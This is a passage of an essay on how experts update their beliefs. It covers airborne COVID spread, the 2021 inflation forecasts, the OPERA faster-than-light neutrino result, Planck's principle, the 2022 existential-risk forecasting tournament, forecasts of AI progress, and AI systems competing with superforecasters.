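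The two theories differed about large indoor outbreaks. In March 2020 an Amsterdam choir performed Bach's *St John Passion*, and 102 of its 130 members soon developed symptoms. Droplets alone might explain this, since the singers could have infected one another in several rounds, although *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* treats such an explanation as impossible. But in May, American investigators reported that 53 of 61 people had fallen ill after a choir practice in Washington State, and nearly all of those infections seem to have happened in one evening.

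Suppose an expert initially thought there was a 30% chance that airborne spread was important, and that each choir outbreak was five times as likely if airborne spread was important than if it wasn't. She should have raised her estimate to 68% after the first outbreak and 91% after the second. In July 2020, 239 scientists signed an appeal to the health agencies, and the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread indoors. Its public guidance did not clearly describe infection through the air beyond close range until the end of April 2021, about a year after the choir outbreaks.

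*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* attributes the resistance to the old conceptual error, groupthink, and officials' reluctance to accept criticism from outsiders. The shortage of masks may also have mattered. The WHO could reasonably have asked the public to leave the best masks for hospital staff while admitting that it did not know how the virus spread. If it had admitted this, more schools and offices might have opened their windows in 2020.

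### Inflation in 2021

Central banks usually wait to raise interest rates when a shortage pushes up prices, because prices often stop rising when the shortage ends, while higher rates can take a year or more to work. The European Central Bank had raised rates in 2011, when oil was expensive, and had to reverse the increases within months. American inflation had stayed mostly below the Federal Reserve's 2% target for a decade, despite repeated warnings that it was about to rise sharply.

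By May 2021 American consumer prices were 5% higher than a year earlier. The Federal Reserve called the rise "transitory", since much of it came from a few items such as used cars. The figures supported this view at first, as monthly inflation fell from 0.9% in June to 0.3% in August. But in October it was 0.9% again, and rents and wages were also rising fast. On 30 November Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, said it was probably time to retire the word "transitory".

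The Federal Reserve publishes its officials' forecasts every three months, so we can see how they updated. These are the median forecasts for its preferred measure of inflation.

| Date of forecast | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Over nine months, Federal Reserve officials raised their inflation forecast for 2021 by 2.9 percentage points and their forecast for 2022 by only 0.6. They accepted each new figure but assumed it had little bearing on the following year. If they had expected half of the surprise to carry over, their December 2021 forecast for 2022 would have been about 3.5%. Inflation in 2022 was nearly 6%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounts for some of the gap, but consumer prices were already rising 7% a year before the invasion.

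In the spring of 2021 it was reasonable to think that inflation would probably be brief. Even Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary who became the best-known critic of that view, said in March that the chance of inflation accelerating was only about one in three. Federal Reserve officials were too sure of their forecasts. As late as December, none of them predicted inflation much above 3% for 2022. They dropped the word "transitory" within three weeks of the October inflation figures, which is fast for any profession, but did not raise interest rates until March 2022.

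Some economists still defend the original view that inflation would be transitory, because it fell to about 3% by June 2023 without a recession, as one would expect if shortages had caused much of it. But "transitory" had no specified time limit, so nobody can say exactly when the prediction failed. Summers's forecasts were not all good either. In June 2022 he said that bringing inflation down might take five years of unemployment above 5%, but unemployment stayed below 4% while inflation fell.

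### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011 a group of physicists called OPERA announced that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, seemed to have travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had gone 730 km through the Earth's crust, from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy, and arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector"* (2011) gives the excess speed as 7.4 km per second, or about 0.0025% of the speed of light. Einstein's theory of relativity does not allow faster-than-light travel, and most physicists did not believe the result.

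Luck alone would produce so large a discrepancy only about once in 500 million tries. But that figure doesn't include the chance of a fault in the equipment. Suppose a physicist gave faster-than-light neutrinos a probability of one in a million, and thought that one careful experiment in a hundred has a hidden fault big enough to produce such a result. The announcement should have raised her probability a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000, which would still have left her almost certain that OPERA was wrong.

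She also had direct evidence against the claim. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and its neutrinos reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years earlier. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison wasn't decisive, but anyone defending the new result had to explain why only high-energy neutrinos travelled faster than light.

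Physicists began looking for the error at once, as OPERA had invited them to do. OPERA itself had avoided drawing conclusions about relativity. Some suspected the statistics, the subject of *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011), because OPERA had timed the neutrinos by matching thousands of arrivals to long pulses of protons. In the autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses, which made the timing simpler, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive sooner than light would have. This ruled out the statistical explanation, but the new test used the same cables and clock. In February 2012 OPERA reported a badly connected optical fibre and a problem with the clock.

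In March, a separate detector in the same Italian laboratory timed seven neutrinos from CERN at the speed of light, as Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*. OPERA repeated its measurement with a special beam that spring, and the anomaly was gone (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012). The final version of OPERA's original paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light.

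The episode took less than a year. The physicists had been at least as sure of relativity as the health agencies were of droplet transmission, but relativity had survived a century of experiments that could have refuted it. The physicists could also have said what would change their minds. On the figures above, two more experiments as strong as OPERA's, with no equipment in common, would have brought the physicist to even odds.

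### What happens when eminent scientists die

Four cases cannot show how often experts hold up progress. The physicist Max Planck thought that they routinely do, and that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and younger people grow up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on biomedical research. From a list of nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists, it took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

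For each paper that a star's laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life, a computer program found the papers on the most similar topics. The researchers treated each of these 3,076 clusters as a small subfield. They compared these subfields with 31,142 others around living stars, chosen because the stars were of similar age and had published similar papers in the same journals and years. The two groups of subfields had developed in the same way until the deaths. The table shows what changed afterwards, leaving out the stars' own papers.

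| Papers in the subfield | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| By people who had written with the star | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the top 1% most cited | +38% |
| All papers | +5.2% (could be chance) |

Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and very few came from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere.

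Few of the stars could have kept newcomers out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to compete with someone so prominent. Consistent with this, newcomers' papers rose by about 18% after the deaths of the better-funded half of the stars, and by only about 1% after the deaths of the rest. The increase also seemed smaller where the star's former collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding, though that evidence is weaker.

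None of this shows that the stars were dogmatic, because the researchers measured who published, not what anyone believed. A star who would gladly have changed her mind might still have deterred newcomers. Citations in later papers suggested that the newcomers generally added new ideas without displacing the old ones. The effect also came mostly from stars who died younger, the opposite of what we would expect if ageing dogmatists were the main obstacle.

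It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they probably took time from other subjects. A dominant figure may also be useful while a field is getting started. In a 2015 version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They left that judgment out of the published version and declined to recommend any policy.

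### Whether older scientists accept new theories later

Planck's remark was about scientific revolutions, whereas the study of deaths covers what Kuhn called normal science. Researchers have tested the remark more directly by comparing scientists' ages with when they accepted a major new theory. David Hull and two colleagues did this in 1978 for British scientists after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Age explained less than a tenth of the differences in whether they accepted evolution. A study of economic historians also found that age had only a weak effect when statistical methods entered their field. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

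The shift from phlogiston to oxygen in eighteenth-century chemistry fits Planck's principle a little better. The first French chemists to accept the new theory, in the 1770s, were middle-aged and close to its author, Antoine Lavoisier. Younger chemists converted faster than older ones only after 1785, when most of the profession was changing its mind. Younger scientists may have more to fear from backing an unproven idea, and may prefer to wait until it seems likely to be accepted.

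New theories also often spread too fast for their opponents' deaths to explain it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years. If a career lasts 40 years, about 30% of a profession will be new after 12. Suppose 10% of geologists accepted the theory at the start and 90% at the end. Even if every newcomer accepted it, about 86% of the geologists who were there throughout must have accepted it too, so most of them changed their minds. Planck's own quantum theory won him a Nobel Prize in 1918, nearly thirty years before he died.

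These studies cover only theories that succeeded, a weakness that a commenter raised in the online discussion *Science advances one funeral at a time*. If older scientists had suppressed some good theories altogether, nobody could have studied how those theories spread. The commenter also noted that senior scientists may accept a theory personally while institutions still deny it money and attention.

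### The claims nobody remembers

Famous stories about stubborn experts are a biased sample, because people mostly tell them when the experts were wrong. Suppose a thousand claims contradict a profession's doctrine, 20 of them are true, and the experts reject them all. The experts are right 98% of the time. If writers later tell the stories of 15 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones, the experts will be wrong in 75% of the stories. The neutrino result is unusual because people still remember it even though it was rightly rejected, partly because it made headlines before it failed.

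True and false claims can look alike at the time. Science-Based Medicine describes John Lykoudis, a Greek family doctor who started treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958 and eventually said he had treated 30,000 patients. An American medical journal rejected his paper in 1966, and two years later the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren's discovery. His treatment probably worked, but he never identified the bacterium, and his evidence was mostly what his patients told him.

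Science-Based Medicine compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes and coffee enemas. Gonzalez also relied on selected cases, treated some patients for free, fought with regulators and asked only for a fair trial. In a study of patients with pancreatic cancer, those who chose his regimen lived about 4 months on average, compared with about 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy. The researchers did not assign patients at random, but the gap is so large that the regimen probably did not work.

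If experts reject nearly every unorthodox claim at first, an outsider can learn almost nothing from their rejection about which ones are true. So people who defend their own theory by saying that doctors laughed at Marshall too are offering no evidence for it. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, published in 2026, argues that *Helicobacter pylori* does not cause ulcers and that the bacterial theory became the consensus through a mistake. This claim is unorthodox now, as Marshall's was in 1984, but defending it requires explaining away the treatment trials, which Marshall's critics did not have to do.

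In 1967, Lykoudis asked the Greek government for a trial on 100 patients, half of whom would receive his ulcer treatment. He said he could understand why officials would not approve the treatment, but not why they refused to test it. This was a good argument, because a claim can be worth testing long before there is enough evidence to believe it. Ulcers affect up to one person in ten, so even a 2% chance of a cure might have justified the expense.

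Testing a thousand claims on 100 patients each would take 100,000 patients. If 20 of the claims were true, and each trial had an 80% chance of supporting a true claim and a 5% chance of supporting a false one, the trials would support about 16 true claims and 49 false ones. Only about a quarter of the supported claims would be true, so specialists would be right to doubt most of them until somebody repeated the trials.

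To assess a profession's judgment, researchers would have to start with all the claims it rejected, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Australian gastroenterologists accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for their 1983 meeting. Marshall's report, one of the eight they rejected, led to a Nobel Prize. To judge the gastroenterologists fairly, a historian would need to find out what became of the other seven.

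## Subject experts, skilled generalists and forecasts of AI progress

A historian judging the gastroenterologists of 1983 has to work out what they believed decades ago, but researchers can collect experts' forecasts in advance. They can also find out what subject knowledge contributes by putting the same questions to good forecasters who don't work in the field. A large project in 2022 tried to do both with questions about threats to humanity, including artificial intelligence (AI).

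### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022, with Tetlock among the researchers. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Some accounts swap the two figures, but her count is probably right because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

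The superforecasters had earned that name in the Good Judgment Project or in later tournaments. The institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that study existential risk. These experts were not typical of their professions. The 14 experts on biological risk included eight graduate students and one professor. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. So the tournament's results may better reflect the views of people who study these risks than the views of people who build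 AI.

Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later the institute put them into teams to discuss the questions and produce team forecasts. Each team also wrote a wiki that gave the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. Participants gave their final forecasts after these exchanges. They could earn money by persuading others, by predicting near-term events, and by guessing what other participants would say. The institute used these guesses as a stand-in for accuracy on questions that nobody can score for decades.

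| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe of any kind | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

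### Why the groups stayed apart

The subject experts and skilled generalists mostly agreed when they had a long record to work from. Astral Codex Ten notes that they gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed most about things that had never happened, such as a pandemic from an engineered germ or an AI that kills everyone.

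Even then, they sometimes agreed on the likelihood of particular events but disagreed on the overall risk. Experts on biological risk put the chance of human extinction from a disease at about 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Yet the two groups' estimates for laboratory leaks and biological weapons attacks were fairly close. Williams suggests that at least one group had not connected its overall estimate with its estimates for specific causes, or that the experts had in mind a cause the questions left out. Only seven of these experts answered the final survey, so the 1% figure is uncertain.

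Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were following Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody expected an embarrassing result on a question about 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, since someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only when it is much more capable would forecast the same way. The mistake about other people's views is harder to excuse, because the participants had spent four months talking to each other.

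Participants also gave practical reasons. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion across too many questions (59), when a few disagreements mattered most, such as how suddenly AI might surpass people. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These complaints suggest that some arguments were never properly considered, so the result does not show that good arguments cannot change people's minds.

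Very small probabilities are also hard to state. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. The experts and generalists were more used to thinking in probabilities and probably less easily swayed by the format, but nobody tested them this way. Part of the eightfold gap on AI could come from how people turn "very unlikely" into a number.

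Events may never show which group's forecast was better. The experts' figure implies a 97% chance that humanity survives to 2100, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio will be 1.03, which is almost no evidence for either side.

### The questions with answers

The near-term questions have proved more useful. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

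Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were less wrong. Three of the questions were about scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). Another was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
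|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four events are close to being one event, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Counted as one, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which is some evidence that the experts understood AI better. The table seems to offer much stronger evidence, since multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the events are independent.

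The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in AI, where they were more accurate. Perhaps they knew something about AI that the superforecasters missed, but people who choose to work on a technology may just expect more of it.

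The superforecasters were cautious because many of them, McCluskey found, saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Relying on the record in this way was sensible, because people had been overrating AI for decades, but it failed when the field changed.

The generalists had some subject knowledge, so their tie with the experts doesn't show that such knowledge adds nothing. One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, and complained of how long it took to read up on an unfamiliar field. Superforecasters who do this are relying on what subject experts have written. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, so some combination of knowledge, skill and effort clearly mattered.

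Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On questions like these, experts can score worse by using their knowledge to imagine changes.

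The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views of the long-run risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. With 38 questions and scores so close together, luck must account for much of the ranking, which would hide any weak correlation. For now, the forecasters' records don't help anyone decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

### A panel that did move

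In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey that asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. One question uses a scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists give probabilities for the level AI will have reached by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panellists' answers from the first survey with their answers about nine months later, in April and May 2026.

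| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and nine months of news halved the gap between the two groups, from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of argument in 2022 had not done this, although the comparison is imperfect because the 2022 gap concerned extinction and this one concerns general importance. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement about what the news meant, as 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Nobody can say whether the panellists moved far enough, since they did not state beforehand how likely each development was under different views of AI.

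By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters no longer expected artificial general intelligence later than the experts did. The survey asked when most panellists would agree that it existed, defining it as affordable AI that outperforms all but the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a 50% chance of its happening by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happened.

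One of the panel's short-run forecasts was about the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long each task would take a skilled person and finds the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

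The experts' forecast implied that the figure would double about every seven months, but it doubled in less than three weeks. One model can jump ahead of a trend, so a single result does not prove the trend wrong. But more than seven months remained, and the panellists had allowed for almost no further progress in that time.

### The unsolved problem in mathematics

AI researchers did worse on a question about mathematics. A survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 people who had published at the leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer as about 2054. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes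 equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

The researchers' median of 2054 allowed some chance of success in 2026. Someone who sees an even chance of success within 30 years, with the same chance each year until it happens, gives it about a 4% chance in the first 21 months, and events with a 4% chance do happen. Still, Todd gave it only 7% by the end of 2027, although he expected faster progress than most people, and he calls his estimate "woefully off". He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

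Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the advance in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Without the rest of Schmidt's record, this one success is weak evidence that he is the better expert, because people picked out the forecast after it came true, as they did with Milton Friedman's forecast of stagflation.

AI researchers also had few of the advantages that help experts become good forecasters. In their daily work they learn how to train models, with feedback within days or weeks. They get almost no practice at predicting when a famous problem will be solved, and many of them presumably know little about those problems. They may therefore be poor at forecasting the technology's effects even if they are highly skilled at building it.

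### Todd's comparison of the forecasters

Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and by a modest amount. He thinks someone who expected the progress that leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

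He included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the expert panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

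Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether that would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misinterpreted test scores. If scores grow by a constant proportion, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large one later. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate.

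His ranking of the groups deserves less confidence than his account of his own mistakes. He chose which forecasts to discuss and did not calculate a common score for them. More importantly, nearly all of the forecasts depended on the speed of AI progress. Progress turned out to be fast, so the most enthusiastic forecasters were bound to look best. If it had stalled, the same comparison would have favoured the sceptics.

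Goldman's advice to check for conflicts of interest is hard to apply to the company leaders. They profit when people believe in AI, so an outsider had good reason to discount what they said, but they had also seen models that nobody else had seen. In this period their inside information apparently outweighed their bias, though an outsider could not have known that beforehand.

Other results suggest that "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey about AI test scores in 2025 and found most of the median forecasts fairly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment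 or economic output, as Todd acknowledges. Although assuming little change was a bad way to predict AI's capabilities, it worked for predicting these economic effects.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now also compete with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters. In February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on the expert panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. In July the institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

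The leading system, Cassi AI's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model evaluates their reasoning and produces a final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between this system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which are often about one-off events and need more judgment than questions about, say, next month's share prices.

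The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on the newer questions, a method it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and seldom revised their forecasts, although discussion and revision are a large part of their usual method. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these are fair objections.

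It also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions they can see the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. *The copier line* compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. A system that repeats the price will score well, but it gives no new information to a client who has already seen the price.

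The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, answer new questions at the same time as AI bots. The professionals have three days for each question and can talk to one another, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots on one set of questions and tests them against the professionals on a different set, which removes bots that did well by luck.

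On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

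| Contest | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals' lead over the bots that season, on 99 questions, could have been luck. Wilson (2026) reports the same about their summer lead in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Still, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

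These results have changed some people's minds. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that they were close. He now works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake too. He had thought that forecasting depended on a feel for how things usually go, which people get from living in the world. He now suspects that people often use judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. He says an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

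### What a forecaster without a career implies

A forecasting bot has no degree, job or colleagues to vouch for it. Its maker may have no standing in the field either, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in Metaculus's spring contest. Credentials are evidently not necessary for good short-run forecasts, and Burgman and colleagues found much the same about status among human experts.

This does not show that doctrine is useless. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including the textbooks and papers in which experts set out their theories, and their forecasts rely on news reports, official statistics and market prices that people produced. A bot's forecasts can draw on a doctrine without any commitment to it, much as Rowbottom said a scientist can work out the consequences of a theory she does not believe. Kuhn's argument was about the commitment that keeps scientists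 working on a hard problem for years, which a forecasting contest does not test.

The bots' success fits the view that expertise consists in following the evidence, because bots have no published opinions to defend and no audience to lose. But de Neufville finds that they are sometimes too confident and sometimes misuse probability. If so, concern for reputation cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. The Metaculus contests are also a poor test of whether a bot that weighs the evidence well on one day would revise its forecast well over three months, because each question is open to the bots for 90 minutes and Metaculus scores the forecast that stands when it closes.

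People who judge experts by their records can most easily accept a machine as an expert, because its score is the main reason to trust it. They should also be the most careful about what the score covers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Cochrane said that economists really study conditional questions like this one. A bot's record can also go out of date quickly, since its maker may replace its model mid-season.

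These contests compare AI with skilled generalists, not with subject experts, who might do better on technical questions in their own fields. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has started to collect the missing evidence. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of the Metaculus community and, for six events, those of experts. Six events are too few to distinguish a small difference in skill from luck, so the group would need to repeat the exercise many times.
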